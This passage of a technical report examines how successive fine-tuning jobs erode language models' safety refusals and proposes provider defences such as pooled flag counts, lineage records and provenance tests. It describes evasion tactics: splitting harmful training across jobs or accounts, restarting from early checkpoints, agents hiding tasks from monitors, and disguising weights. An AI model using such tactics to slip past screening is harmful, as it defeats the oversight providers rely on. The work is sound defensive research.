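Guo and colleagues' absolute scores are also hard to reconcile with other measurements. Mistral's starting score of 88.7 means it refused at least 66% of harmful requests, even if it was perfectly truthful and unbiased. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that a version of the same model answered 52.1% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Different versions, requests and classifiers could account for some of the gap. The direction of Guo and colleagues' results, which the other chains confirm, deserves more trust than the size of each drop.

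In a third study of true chains, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three newer models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. They report that with ordinary training, harmful compliance averaged over the checkpoints after each job was 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.6% for Qwen3-4B. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B had answered 2.1% of harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B 3.2%. The average over checkpoints confirms the damage, but we can't tell from it whether the damage grew from job to job.

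Bach and colleagues also tried leaving out the training examples that would have changed the weights most. This lowered the three averages to 10.2%, 18.3% and 6.0% without any safety data. The method kept only about a fifth of the examples, but training on a random fifth helped much less.

### One job or three

The most useful comparison for a provider worried about divided training is between one job and several jobs with the same data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado don't make this comparison, but their figures allow a rough version. After one job on 5,000 code examples, harmful compliance was 30.4% for Llama-3 and 59.2% for Mistral. When they split a code dataset of the same size into three successive jobs, with the same total number of weight updates, harmful compliance ended at about 28.7% for Llama-3 and 69.6% for Mistral.

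Splitting the data made almost no difference to Llama-3 and left Mistral about ten points worse. Each figure comes from a single run, and with 240 requests the sampling error alone is about three points, so the Mistral result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Still, splitting the data did not make either model much safer.

The total amount of training seems to matter a lot. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied the length of single fine-tuning jobs. On harmless programming data, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 28.5% after 5 epochs, 36.4% after 10 and 45.0% after 20. Harmless mathematics data raised it less, to 7.6%, 9.4% and 14.5% at the same points. Compliance also kept rising with longer training in the Mistral and Qwen models they tested. The study did not test successive jobs,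 but a chain of jobs on similar data resembles one long job. Limiting the epochs in each job would therefore not limit the total if customers could keep adding jobs.

There is some theory about why damage might build up during training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks how the weights drift cumulatively towards unsafe directions as a model trains on harmless data. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical account of a single run. They assume that safety depends on a small set of directions and that harmless training starts out almost at right angles to them. The curvature of the customer's training objective then bends the path towards those directions. If t is training time and γ measures the strength of this bending, the distance moved along the safety directions grows at least in proportion to γt². The loss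 of safety grows with the square of that distance, multiplied by a sharpness λ, which gives

loss ∝ λ(γt²)² = λγ²t⁴.

Early in training, doubling the length of a job would multiply this lower bound on the loss of safety by 16. A short job could therefore look harmless even if a longer job on the same data would do visible damage.

The formula shouldn't be applied to a whole chain, because each new dataset changes the training objective and training no longer follows the same path. In Guo and colleagues' chain, the loss of safety after three jobs was 3.6 times the loss after one, whereas a fourth-power law would give 81 times. The chains therefore provide no direct support for the theory, but they don't refute it either, because it concerns early training and measures safety differently.

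The theory also raises a doubt about projection. Springer and colleagues argue that keeping the first updates away from the safety directions isn't enough, because later updates curve back toward them. SafeAnchor projects every update and recomputes the directions between jobs. When Guo and colleagues left out this recomputation, the three-job score fell from 85.2 to 80.1, so the directions seem to move, though not fast enough to make the projection useless. Other projection methods have been less reliable. Safe LoRA, which adjusts the adapter after training, raised the score of Guo and colleagues' Llama chain from 43.6 to 61.3. At the setting used in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's main comparison, it helped Llama-3 but left Mistral slightly worse than with no protection.

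### Later jobs can undo earlier ones

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of refusals as a form of forgetting and applies methods from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without losing old ones. The study gave a Llama-2 model safety training and then ran only one customer job, so it did not test successive customer jobs. After a job on harmless mathematics, the model answered 66.0% of harmful requests. It answered 0.5% when the job also included 250 stored safety examples and trained the model to reproduce its earlier outputs on them.

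Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested rehearsal over whole chains of jobs. When each job included examples of refusals, Mistral's final compliance with harmful requests averaged 1.0%, compared with 52.1% for the root model. But it then refused 66.4% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, up from 13.0%. Training it to match the root model's outputs instead left compliance at 46.7% and refusals of harmless requests at 18.1%, both fairly close to the root model's rates. Guo and colleagues got much less benefit from mixing 10% safety data into each job, which left Llama at 64.8 after three jobs, so the details of the rehearsal evidently matter.

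A model can also forget harmful training. In eight of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's twelve chains, at least one later job reduced harmful compliance, although none of the data was meant to teach safety. Most of these reductions were small, but harmful compliance fell from 72.9% to 57.9% after one Mistral job and from 38.8% to 24.6% after one Llama-3 job. Zhang and colleagues found that gradients from harmless data mostly pointed against the safety gradients but sometimes pointed the same way, which may explain how later jobs can reduce harmful compliance.

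Later training often weakens the effects of earlier training. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran safety training and ability training in both orders, and safety suffered more when the ability training came second. Ordinary skills can be lost in the same way. In one of Bach and colleagues' chains, Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on mathematics and then on medicine, and the medical job cut its mathematics accuracy by 32.5 points.

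A customer's later harmless jobs could plausibly weaken the effect of an earlier harmful one, but none of these studies tested this directly by training a model on harmful data and then on harmless data. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 67.1% to 55.3% after the medical job, then recovered to 64.5% after a reading comprehension job that contained no mathematics lessons. The medical job seems to have disrupted the skill without removing it, and a harmful habit might survive harmless training in the same way. A provider therefore shouldn't assume that a later harmless job has removed the harmful effect, or that an old harmful job still has its full effect. It needs a current test of the model as well as a record of its training.

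### Would the same happen on a hosted service?

All the models in these chains are small, with between 4 and 9 billion parameters, and several are old (Llama-2 dates from 2023). The results also vary a lot between models of similar size. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's check on Gemma-2-9B, harmful compliance rose only from 2.1% to an average of 8.5% over the six orders. A current commercial model with better safety training might resist the loss of safety at least as well. But Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models reverted more strongly to their behaviour before safety training, so a larger model won't necessarily be more resistant.

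Providers may also train differently from the published studies. Guo and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0002 and three epochs per job, as did Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. A provider could choose gentler settings or mix safety examples into every job without telling the customer. Safety might then erode much less over successive jobs than it did in those studies, or the model might become too cautious instead.

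The bigger limitation is that these researchers chose data to teach useful tasks, so they measured a side effect rather than an attack. Someone who chose data to weaken refusals would need far fewer jobs, as the two-job attack by Xie and colleagues showed. The chains of harmless jobs are better evidence of what a provider should expect from honest customers. They suggest that a model fine-tuned many times may have lost much of its safety training even though nobody intended harm. They don't show whether an attacker could keep every job within the provider's limits.

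### An experiment that would settle it

Google would be well placed to test this, since it lets customers tune Gemini models repeatedly and controls the training. It could take one large harmless dataset and train a current model on it in a single job, in three successive jobs and in twelve. The total number of updates and the learning rate would have to be the same in each case. Five repeats would show how much of any difference was due to chance. After every job, Google would run its usual safety checks and give the model the same 1,000 harmful requests, along with 1,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous. The sampling error would be about 1.5 points, small enough to confirm or rule out a difference like the ten-point one in the Mistral comparison.

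A second set of chains of jobs would use different subjects in several orders, to test whether order matters as much as it did for Llama-3. To test whether later harmless training reverses a loss of safety, Google's staff could deliberately weaken a model's refusals, keep the model off the public service, and then train it on harmless data to see how much of the damage remained.

If one job and twelve jobs did equal damage, the provider could focus on a model's total training, however the customer had divided it. If twelve jobs did more damage, the number of jobs would itself be a risk. If none of the harmless chains made the model less safe, the loss of refusals in a customer's model would be much stronger evidence of hostile training than it is today.

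## Why can every job pass when the whole would fail?

Checks on separate jobs can miss harmful training for three reasons, and fixing one does not fix the others. Each job may contain too little evidence to act on. The provider may measure each job's damage from a starting point that changes with every job. Or the harm may lie in how the examples relate to one another, so that no single example shows it.

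### Weak evidence adds up

Suppose a classifier flags 1% of the lines in honest customers' files (all the numbers in this example are invented). An honest file of 1,000 lines will then have 10 flags on average. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1.

A file with 16 flags is 1.9 standard deviations above the average. About one honest file in twenty has at least that many, so a provider could hardly reject every file with 16 or more flags.

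If one customer submits ten such files, they contain 160 flags in total. Ten honest files would have about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the total is six standard deviations too high. An honest customer would have less than a one in ten million chance of reaching it by luck. The provider can detect this excess by keeping the flag counts from all ten files and adding them up, even though no single file is more suspicious than before.

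The same calculation works for any number of jobs. Let n be the number of lines in each job, p the flag rate in honest files and q this customer's rate. After k jobs, the expected excess of flags is kn(q − p). The variances of independent counts add up, so the variance of the total is knp(1 − p), and the excess measured in standard deviations is

zₖ = kn(q − p) / √(knp(1 − p)) = √k · z₁.

The excess grows in proportion to k, the number of jobs, and the noise in proportion to √k, so their ratio also grows in proportion to √k. A customer with a flag rate of 1.6% passes three standard deviations at the third job. At a flag rate of 1.2%, the excess is a third as large, so passing that threshold takes about nine times as much data, or 23 jobs. Since k and n appear only as a product, ten files of 1,000 lines give the same result as one file of 10,000. Dividing the data among jobs therefore doesn't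 help an attacker evade this count if the provider pools them all.

Per-job screening could catch some of this customer's files, because their actual flag counts would vary around 16. Suppose the provider rejects any file with 20 or more flags, a threshold that about one honest file in 300 would reach. Each of the customer's files would have about a 19% chance of rejection, so at least one of the ten would probably be rejected, but about eight would still get through. A limit of 130 flags across all ten jobs would catch the customer about 99% of the time, and only about one honest customer in 500 would exceed it by chance.

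Security teams already use this principle. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested it on sets of three faint anomalies, such as access at odd hours, that involved the same person or service within a few hours. Alerts based on known signatures caught 25% of the sets. A method that added up the anomalies for each person or service, giving more weight to rare ones, caught 70%, with 30 false alarms a day. When limited to 10 false alarms a day, this method caught 37% and the signature-based alerts caught none.

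The gain can be larger when the original signal is very poor. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a platform with users and drivers where one warning sign was right only 16% of the time and would have raised more than 20,000 alerts in a day. After the system combined the sign across connected users and drivers, over 91% of its flags were right.

### Honest customers who differ from the average

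A security company that tunes a model to explain malware reports, or a medical firm whose files discuss overdoses, may also have a flag rate of 1.6%. Pooling catches them too, because chance errors average out over many jobs but a lasting difference does not, whatever its cause. Like the attacker, each would be six standard deviations above the average honest customer after ten jobs, and more than ten standard deviations above after thirty.

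The first formula hides this because it gives every honest customer the same flag rate. Suppose instead that honest customers' rates vary, with a standard deviation of τ. The total then has a second source of variance, and

zₖ = kn(q − p) / √(knp(1 − p) + (knτ)²).

As k grows, the second term under the root dominates and zₖ levels off at (q − p)/τ. The table uses the same invented figures as before, with τ set at 0.3 percentage points.

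| Jobs pooled | Flags expected | Flags found | Deviations if honest rates are all equal | Deviations if honest rates vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 48 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 160 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 300 | 480 | 10.4 | 2.0 |

When flag rates vary widely among honest customers, thirty jobs from one customer are hardly more incriminating than ten. The provider learns that customer's flag rate very precisely, but many honest customers have similar rates. Comparing security firms only with other security firms would help the honest ones, but it would also help any attacker who could pass for a security firm.

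This problem already occurs in neighbouring fields. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents inside a company and sends suspicious sessions to human analysts. The analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false. The other 17% were correct but not malicious, and most of those came from the company's own offensive-security teams and penetration testers, whose job is to attack its systems.

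Repeated data causes a similar error. A customer who updates a model every month may upload last month's examples again with a few new ones, and the classifier will repeat its mistakes on the old ones. The formulas would treat those repeats as independent evidence, so a provider should count each distinct example once. Even then, a high pooled count is a better reason to read the customer's data closely than to reject it.

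### Measuring from the parent or from the root

The choice of reference point matters when the provider tests the trained model and limits how much safety a job may cost. Suppose each job may lose up to 5% of its parent's safety score (again an invented limit). A customer whose jobs each lose exactly 5% will pass every time, and after ten jobs the model will have

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

of the root's score. If the provider applies the same limit to the loss since the root, as SafeAnchor does, the first job just passes, at 95%, and the second fails, at about 90%. With losses of 1% per job, the comparison with the root fails at the sixth job and the comparison with the parent never does.

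Small losses are also hard to measure. Suppose the safety score is the share of 200 harmful requests that the model refuses, the root refuses 90%, and the provider draws new requests for each test. A 5% relative loss lowers the rate to 85.5%. The standard error of the difference between the two results is about 3.3 points, so the provider could reasonably attribute the 4.5-point drop to chance. After ten such losses, the rate would be about 54%, almost nine standard errors below the root's.

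Medical device regulation has a rule for small changes that add up. In the United States, many manufacturers must notify the FDA before selling a device, but they may later make minor changes without notifying it again. The FDA advises them to compare the device after each change with the version in their most recently cleared submission. They should submit again once the cumulative effect of the changes passes the legal threshold. Until then, they must document each change.

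The FDA's reference point moves only when the agency clears a new version. A provider could likewise let a fully reviewed model replace the root as the reference. Reviewers would have to judge whether the model was safe enough in itself, because losses would again accumulate if each review accepted a further 5%.

An absolute test of the finished model, like those at OpenAI and Microsoft, avoids this problem because it compares the model with a fixed standard rather than an earlier version. For whatever it measures, the test covers the combined effect of all the jobs, and the provider doesn't need to know how many there were or what they contained.

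Such a test may still allow some damage. If the root answers 1% of harmful requests and the limit is 10%, a customer can weaken the model considerably and still pass. But one job could do that much damage as easily as ten, so dividing the training brings no advantage. The serious gaps are the subjects and situations the test doesn't cover.

A company that hosts many open-weight models may find it hard to set one absolute limit, because the models differ so much before any customer trains them. In the tests described earlier, one root answered about half of the harmful requests and others only a few per cent. The company might prefer to limit how far tuning reduces a model's refusals, and would then have to measure that loss from the root. The parent's score would still help show which job did the damage.

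### Harm that no single example shows

Adding up flags works only if harmful data is flagged more often than honest data. If q equals p, the formula gives zero for any number of jobs. Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute showed that checking examples individually has a basic limit, because every example in a harmful set can be harmless by itself. They called for work on defences that check many examples together.

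Discrimination is a familiar example of harm that appears only in a collection. Suppose a lender fine-tunes a model on 2,000 past decisions, half from each of two districts with equally creditworthy applicants. The lender approved 70% of applications from one district and 60% from the other. Each refusal has a plausible reason, so a reviewer reading the file line by line finds nothing wrong. Comparing the districts shows a gap of ten percentage points, or 4.7 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. A model trained on the file can learn that pattern.

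Dividing the data weakens even this comparison. If the lender spread the decisions evenly over ten jobs, the gap in a typical file would be only 1.5 standard errors. A check that compared examples within each file would miss a pattern that was clear in the whole set.

The lender's case is easy because the reviewer knows which groups to compare. A provider looking for an unknown kind of harm would have to try many comparisons, and some would look suspicious by chance. Out of 1,000 comparisons where no real difference exists, more than 100 would show a gap of at least 1.5 standard errors in either direction. Pooling data helps a real gap stand out from the accidental ones, but the provider still has to think of the right comparison. The provider could instead test the finished model, but someone would then have to think of the right questions to ask it.

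### Detectors that remember a user's queries

Researchers have studied the same problem in ordinary use, where a person divides a harmful request into queries that look innocent separately. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a detector that uses a classifier to score how suspicious each query is and keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring queries from the user's whole history. A language model then reads them together and judges whether the user is harmful. Harmless queries don't push out the evidence, as they could if the detector kept only the latest ones.

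The researchers tested it on simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier queries. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, adding the user's history to single queries raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. It raised AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a version of Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard that they had trained on such queries, so a history helps more when the model can reason about it.

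When the detector was set to catch 90% of harmful cases, and one in 100 queries from harmful users was harmful, 13% of its flags were correct, compared with 1.5% for single queries. A provider that blocked everyone the detector flagged would still mostly be blocking honest users.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what the model has supplied instead of how suspicious the user seems. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model marks which of these the assistant's answers contained, and the system merges the marks from all of the user's sessions. It raises an alert when the user has collected a large enough share of the components for any one attack. Repeated or harmless answers add nothing to the record.

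In a test on 336 scenarios, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks. Giving a judge the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's history caught 72.0%, and merging the components caught 75.0%. Most of the gain came from using the user's history, and the method of summarising it mattered less. The attacks came from only two areas of harm, and the system can recognise only those that an expert has already broken down.

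Pooling can also help across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, grouped similar conversations from different users and had a language model review the suspicious groups. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this method caught 65.8% of attack campaigns and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best monitor of single conversations caught 55% at the same false positive rate. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large.

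### From queries to training

None of these detectors was built for fine-tuning jobs, so they support screening across jobs only by analogy. The analogy is weakest for a chain of jobs, because the provider holds the resulting model and can more easily test it as a whole. Isak and Dressman point out that a person who divides a request extracts the harm piece by piece, and the provider never sees the pieces assembled. When someone instead adds harm gradually to a shared product, such as a company's code, a reviewer can in principle examine the accumulated result. A chain of fine-tuning jobs resembles this second case.

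A reviewer who has the finished product can still misjudge it. Isak and Dressman cite an experiment in which coding agents introduced a vulnerability through a series of innocent-looking tasks, and AI reviewers approved about a quarter of the resulting flawed changes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes another experiment, by Hills and colleagues, in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were just given more history missed it, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it. A provider that gave a reviewer all of a customer's old files might still miss the harm for the same reason.

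Parallel jobs and jobs under several accounts are closer to divided queries, since they produce separate models and no combined model to test. A provider could use a customer's history to notice that they keep submitting slightly suspicious data. But the 2025 detector relies on harmful queries being more suspicious on average than harmless ones, so its history would contain no useful signal for the kind of data that Davies and colleagues describe.

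Training gives the provider more time to catch a divided attack than a live conversation does. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors could often recognise a divided attack but were poor at raising the alarm after the agent's first harmful step and before the attack was complete. A late alarm may be worthless in a live conversation, but a fine-tuned model can't do harm until the provider releases it, so the provider can finish a slow review of earlier jobs first.

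The provider must also link the history to the right person. The 2025 detector relies on the assumption that each user keeps one stable account, and Isak and Dressman make the same assumption. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that remembering past queries helps only if the service groups them by who will combine the answers. They also found that the number of honest users the service wrongly blocks depends on how those users' queries fall into groups. The equivalent for training is to group jobs by the customer behind them, which is straightforward within one account but much harder across several.

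## How would a provider screen a model's whole training history?

Within one account, the provider knows who ordered each job and holds the final model, which carries the effects of all the training. Lineage screening uses both. When a customer submits a new job, the provider looks up the earlier jobs that produced the starting model and judges the old and new training together. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI don't describe such a procedure in their public guides, so the one below is a proposed design, though most of its parts already exist.

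### The procedure

After each job, the provider adds an entry to the lineage record, containing:

- the parent, down to the exact version or checkpoint
- a fingerprint of the training data
- the training method and settings, including the seed
- the flag counts and test scores, with the version of each check

The fingerprint can be a hash, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data does. If the provider keeps a separate hash for each example, it can delete the text and still recognise examples that a customer uploads again and count them once, but only if they are exact copies.

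When a new job arrives, the provider then:

1. follows the parents back to the root
2. adds up the flags from every file on that path, or screens all the files again as one dataset
3. trains the model, tests it and compares its score with the root's
4. allows the model, sends it to a reviewer or refuses it

Adding up flags takes almost no work, and it can reveal an excess too small to notice in any single file. Screening the combined data can also find patterns that run across files, and it applies the same version of the classifier to all of them. But if the provider rereads all the data at each job, a chain of twelve equal jobs means reading 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 files instead of 12. A provider could reasonably add up the flags every time and reread the data only when the count or the model's test score looks bad.

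### What Google and Microsoft already record

A continuous tuning request at Google Cloud contains much of the information for such an entry: the tuned model, the dataset's location, the number of epochs, the adapter size and the learning-rate multiplier. The location is a cloud storage address, and the file there may change later, so the provider would also need a hash of the file. If a customer leaves out the model's version number, Google uses the default version. That default may change, so the record should contain the version Google used.

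By default, Google files a further-tuned model as a new version of the old one, but a provider can't determine a model's ancestry from its version number. If a customer tunes version 1 twice, the results can become versions 2 and 3, although neither descends from the other. The provider therefore has to trace each model's parent through the job requests. The search is short because Google accepts only models tuned on or after 11 July 2025 as starting points for continuous tuning.

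Microsoft names each tuned model using the base model's name, "ft" and the identifier of the job that produced it. To train the model further, a customer gives that name as the starting point. Microsoft can thus look up the job, see which model it started from, and repeat this until it reaches the base model.

Both companies need these links to run the jobs, so the links aren't evidence that either company screens by lineage. Microsoft's data terms suggest that it keeps only pass-or-fail verdicts from its tests. If so, the lack of detailed test results may be the bigger gap.

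### A chain of four jobs and a branch

Suppose an online pharmacy fine-tunes an assistant four times in a row, then goes back to the second model and trains it differently. The numbers here are invented. Each training file has 1,000 different lines, and the classifier would flag 10 lines in an average honest file. After each job, the provider tests the model with 1,000 harmful requests. The root model answers 2% of them.

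| Job | Starts from | Flags in file | Flags since root (expected) | Harmful requests answered | Change from parent | Change from root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | 12 | 12 (10) | 3.0% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | job 1 | 15 | 27 (20) | 4.5% | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 3 | job 2 | 17 | 44 (30) | 6.5% | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| 4 | job 3 | 16 | 60 (40) | 9.0% | +2.5 | +7.0 |
| 5 | job 2 | 9 | 36 (30) | 3.5% | −1.0 | +1.5 |

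The provider sends a model to a reviewer if the number of flags in its lineage is more than three standard deviations above the expected number, or if the share of harmful requests it answers is at least three percentage points higher than the root model's. If that share is more than six points higher, the provider refuses the model.

No single file is more than 2.2 standard deviations above the average, and no model is three points worse than its parent, so the same limits applied to one job at a time would let everything through. When the provider applies them to the whole lineage, job 3 goes to a reviewer because of its test score. The reviewer reads the 44 flagged lines, finds ordinary questions about overdoses and drug interactions, and releases the model. The model from job 4 is seven points worse than the root model, so the provider refuses it. The flag count has also passed its limit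 by then, at 3.2 standard deviations, but that is weak evidence against a pharmacy, whose honest files may well get more flags than average. The provider can refuse the model for answering too many harmful requests without deciding what the customer intended.

The lineage of job 5 contains jobs 1, 2 and 5. Jobs 3 and 4 did not contribute to its weights, so their flags don't count, and the model passes. This is fair to the pharmacy, but a hostile customer could also return to an early model after each refusal and start again with a lineage that has few flags. The provider therefore still needs to count refusals by account.

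The provider can also use the record to trace forward from a job to later ones. If a reviewer later discovers that the data in job 2 was harmful, the provider can find the models built on that job, here those from jobs 3, 4 and 5, and test or withdraw them.

### How far scores move by chance

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data can produce different safety scores. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama and Mistral models on general instruction data, with five seeds for each combination. They gave each of the 150 resulting checkpoints 440 harmful requests at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 0.7 its answers vary.

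In the most extreme case, with the same data and settings, a Llama model answered 73% or 82% of the 440 requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. A provider that allowed a rise of, say, five points could pass or fail the same file by chance.

Two sources of chance contribute to that gap. First, training with a new seed produces a different model, which may actually be less safe. The provider is right to withhold the less safe model, but it shouldn't treat the failure as proof that the data was bad. It should also count a rerun with a new seed as another attempt. Second, the same model can score differently each time it is tested at a temperature above 0. Fraser and colleagues found that this variation was generally larger in tuned models than in the originals. Repeating the test reduces its effect.

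A provider can work out how much room to leave for sampling error. If a model answers a share p of harmful requests and the test uses m fresh ones, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / m).

With p = 2% and m = 1,000, that is 0.44 points. Suppose the provider has tested the root so often that its score is practically exact. A limit of 1.0 point above the root would then raise a false alarm for about 1% of models that are exactly as safe as the root. But the provider tests a chain after every job, and over twelve jobs the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%. Keeping that chance at 1% for the whole chain would require a limit of about 1.4 points. The pharmacy's three-point limit is looser than this, although a seed effect as large as the one in the Llama model would still exceed it. Those models answered most harmful requests, and I expect smaller swings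 in a model that answers only a few per cent.

The Llama models answered more harmful requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. The lineage record should therefore include the temperature of each test, and the provider should test at the settings its customers can use.

In a smaller experiment on OpenAI's service, versions of GPT-4o-mini that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned answered fewer harmful requests than the original, which suggests that OpenAI adds some protection during or after training. However, when the tuned models did comply, they sometimes produced threats and insults that the original had not. A provider that compared only the number of refusals would have seen only the improvement.

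### When the record has gaps

Microsoft's customers can delete their training files and tuned models. If the provider keeps the flag counts, hashes and scores, it can still add up the evidence, but it can't reread the data. Its privacy commitments determine how long it may keep these records.

If the data has gone but the weights remain, the provider can study what training changed in them. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from the tuned model's,

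ΔW = W_tuned − W_base,

and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the change was largest. They then watch how strongly those directions respond when people use the model, and flag anything outside the normal range. On models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches off refusals, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of uses, with a false positive rate below 1%. It needed no training data. For a chain, the provider would subtract the root and not the parent, so that ΔW covered every job. The results are less informative about slow erosion, because a backdoor is one distinct behaviour and a gradual loss of refusals may be spread over many small changes.

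A provider can still trace a model's training history after a customer copies it. Microsoft lets customers copy a checkpoint between subscriptions only within the same tenant, the directory that holds an organisation's accounts, according to the company post *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (Muralidharan, 2025). Microsoft can therefore see that the two subscriptions are connected. But the customer can train the copy further, and deleting the original doesn't affect it, so the lineage record has to go with the copy and survive the original's deletion. On services such as Tinker, where people can load checkpoints published by strangers, the provider could use the earlier customer's scores without showing the new customer any of the data.

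A merged model has two or more parents. If the merge happens on the provider's own service, the model's entry can list them all, and the provider follows each line back to the root, counting shared jobs once. The provider also has to test the merged model itself, since combining individually harmless adapters can produce a harmful model.

Weights that a customer imports come with no record of their earlier training. The provider should identify the public model they came from and compare the imported model with it. The imported model may already have lost most of its refusals, so if the provider used it as the baseline for later models, they would seem safe by comparison.

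A retired root is a problem mainly when models tuned from it are still in use. Under Microsoft's schedule, existing customers can tune GPT-4o for at least six months after it retires and run the tuned models for a year. Microsoft returns an error for any request to a retired model, so outsiders can't test the root during that year. Microsoft itself probably can, because it tunes models with LoRA. A LoRA adapter normally needs the original weights, so Microsoft has to keep them for as long as it serves the tuned models. Storing the root's old scores would not be enough, because the root has to be scored again whenever the test changes. OpenAI shuts down tuned models at the same time as their base model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027.

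### Working out a model's ancestry

Researchers have developed ways to infer a model's ancestry when nobody recorded it, or when the record may be false. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) defined the task of rebuilding a whole family tree of models from their weights alone. Much of the work since concerns public model libraries, where people often omit or misstate which model they started from.

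Weights give the clearest evidence. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares small samples taken from the same positions in each model, which means reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a model of about 15 gigabytes. The tool picked the correct parent from eight candidates for all 13 models in the main test, and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. These results are promising, but they cover too few models to give a reliable error rate. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested a different comparison on more than 110 pairs, and it separated models that share a base from models that only belong to the same series. Its similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first.

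A host that doesn't have the weights can compare the models' answers instead. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give a tuned model and its suspected parent the same random prompts and count how often they choose the same next token. If the suspected parent agrees with the tuned model significantly more often than every unrelated control model does, they conclude that one descends from the other. On more than 600 models, with 3,000 prompts each, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. When they named one suspected parent in advance, almost every reported match was correct. The test did much worse when they used too few control models.

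These comparisons mostly identify the base model. For lineage screening, the provider also needs the steps in between. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, start from the fact that training raises the probability a model gives to its training answers, and that later models inherit some of this rise. Suppose model m may have been trained from model f. For each task, they calculate the average change δ in the log-probability of the answers from f to m. If f really is the parent, one task should show a large rise and the others almost none. If f is a grandparent, two tasks should rise, and if f is a descendant of m, at least one should fall. The score

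s = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

is therefore highest for a true parent, where δ₁ is the largest change, δ₂ the second largest and δ_min the lowest. An algorithm then picks the tree with the highest total score.

On 25 trees of seven or nine models, this method identified the correct parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% of the time with other examples of the same tasks. Random guessing would be right at most 17% of the time. Detection of traces from earlier jobs fell most, from 92% with the training examples to 46% with other examples. A provider that has kept its customers' data can therefore check fairly well whether an old file left a trace in a current model, but it needs a separate test to tell whether the file had a harmful effect.

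Ogawa and colleagues also report that when all the weights were available, they found every link in every tree by measuring the distances between the weights. This didn't show which model in each link was trained from the other, but a provider that knows the root can work that out, because every link must lead away from it. A company that hosts all the models therefore has little need to infer the links from outputs. However, the trees were small, and none had a gap like those left when a model is deleted.

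Their method doesn't cover merges, but Bin Adil and Aamir's does. A root W₀ with two adapters added has the weights W₁ + W₂ − W₀, where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two separately tuned models. Common merging methods all produce weighted sums roughly like this one, with coefficients that add up to one. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool estimates the coefficients by least squares. It first subtracts the root from every model, because models tuned from the same root are otherwise too alike to tell apart. For a merge that its maker described as 36%, 34% and 30% of three models, the estimates were 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. The method needs a list of candidate source models, and when the list left out a model's true parent, it gave a misleading coefficient of 44% to a grandparent. A provider that stores its customers' adapters already has this list. *FNF* (2026) describes another method, which compares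 activity inside the models and traced a merge of three models back to its sources.

None of these methods is reliable when someone is trying to hide a model's origin. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was, and Bin Adil and Aamir warn that deliberately rearranging the weights defeats most of their signals. They also point out that comparing weights can't detect distillation, in which a new model learns from another's answers and shares none of its weights. A provenance test can support an imported model's claimed origin, but the provider still needs to test how the model behaves.

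### Cheaper ways to control a chain

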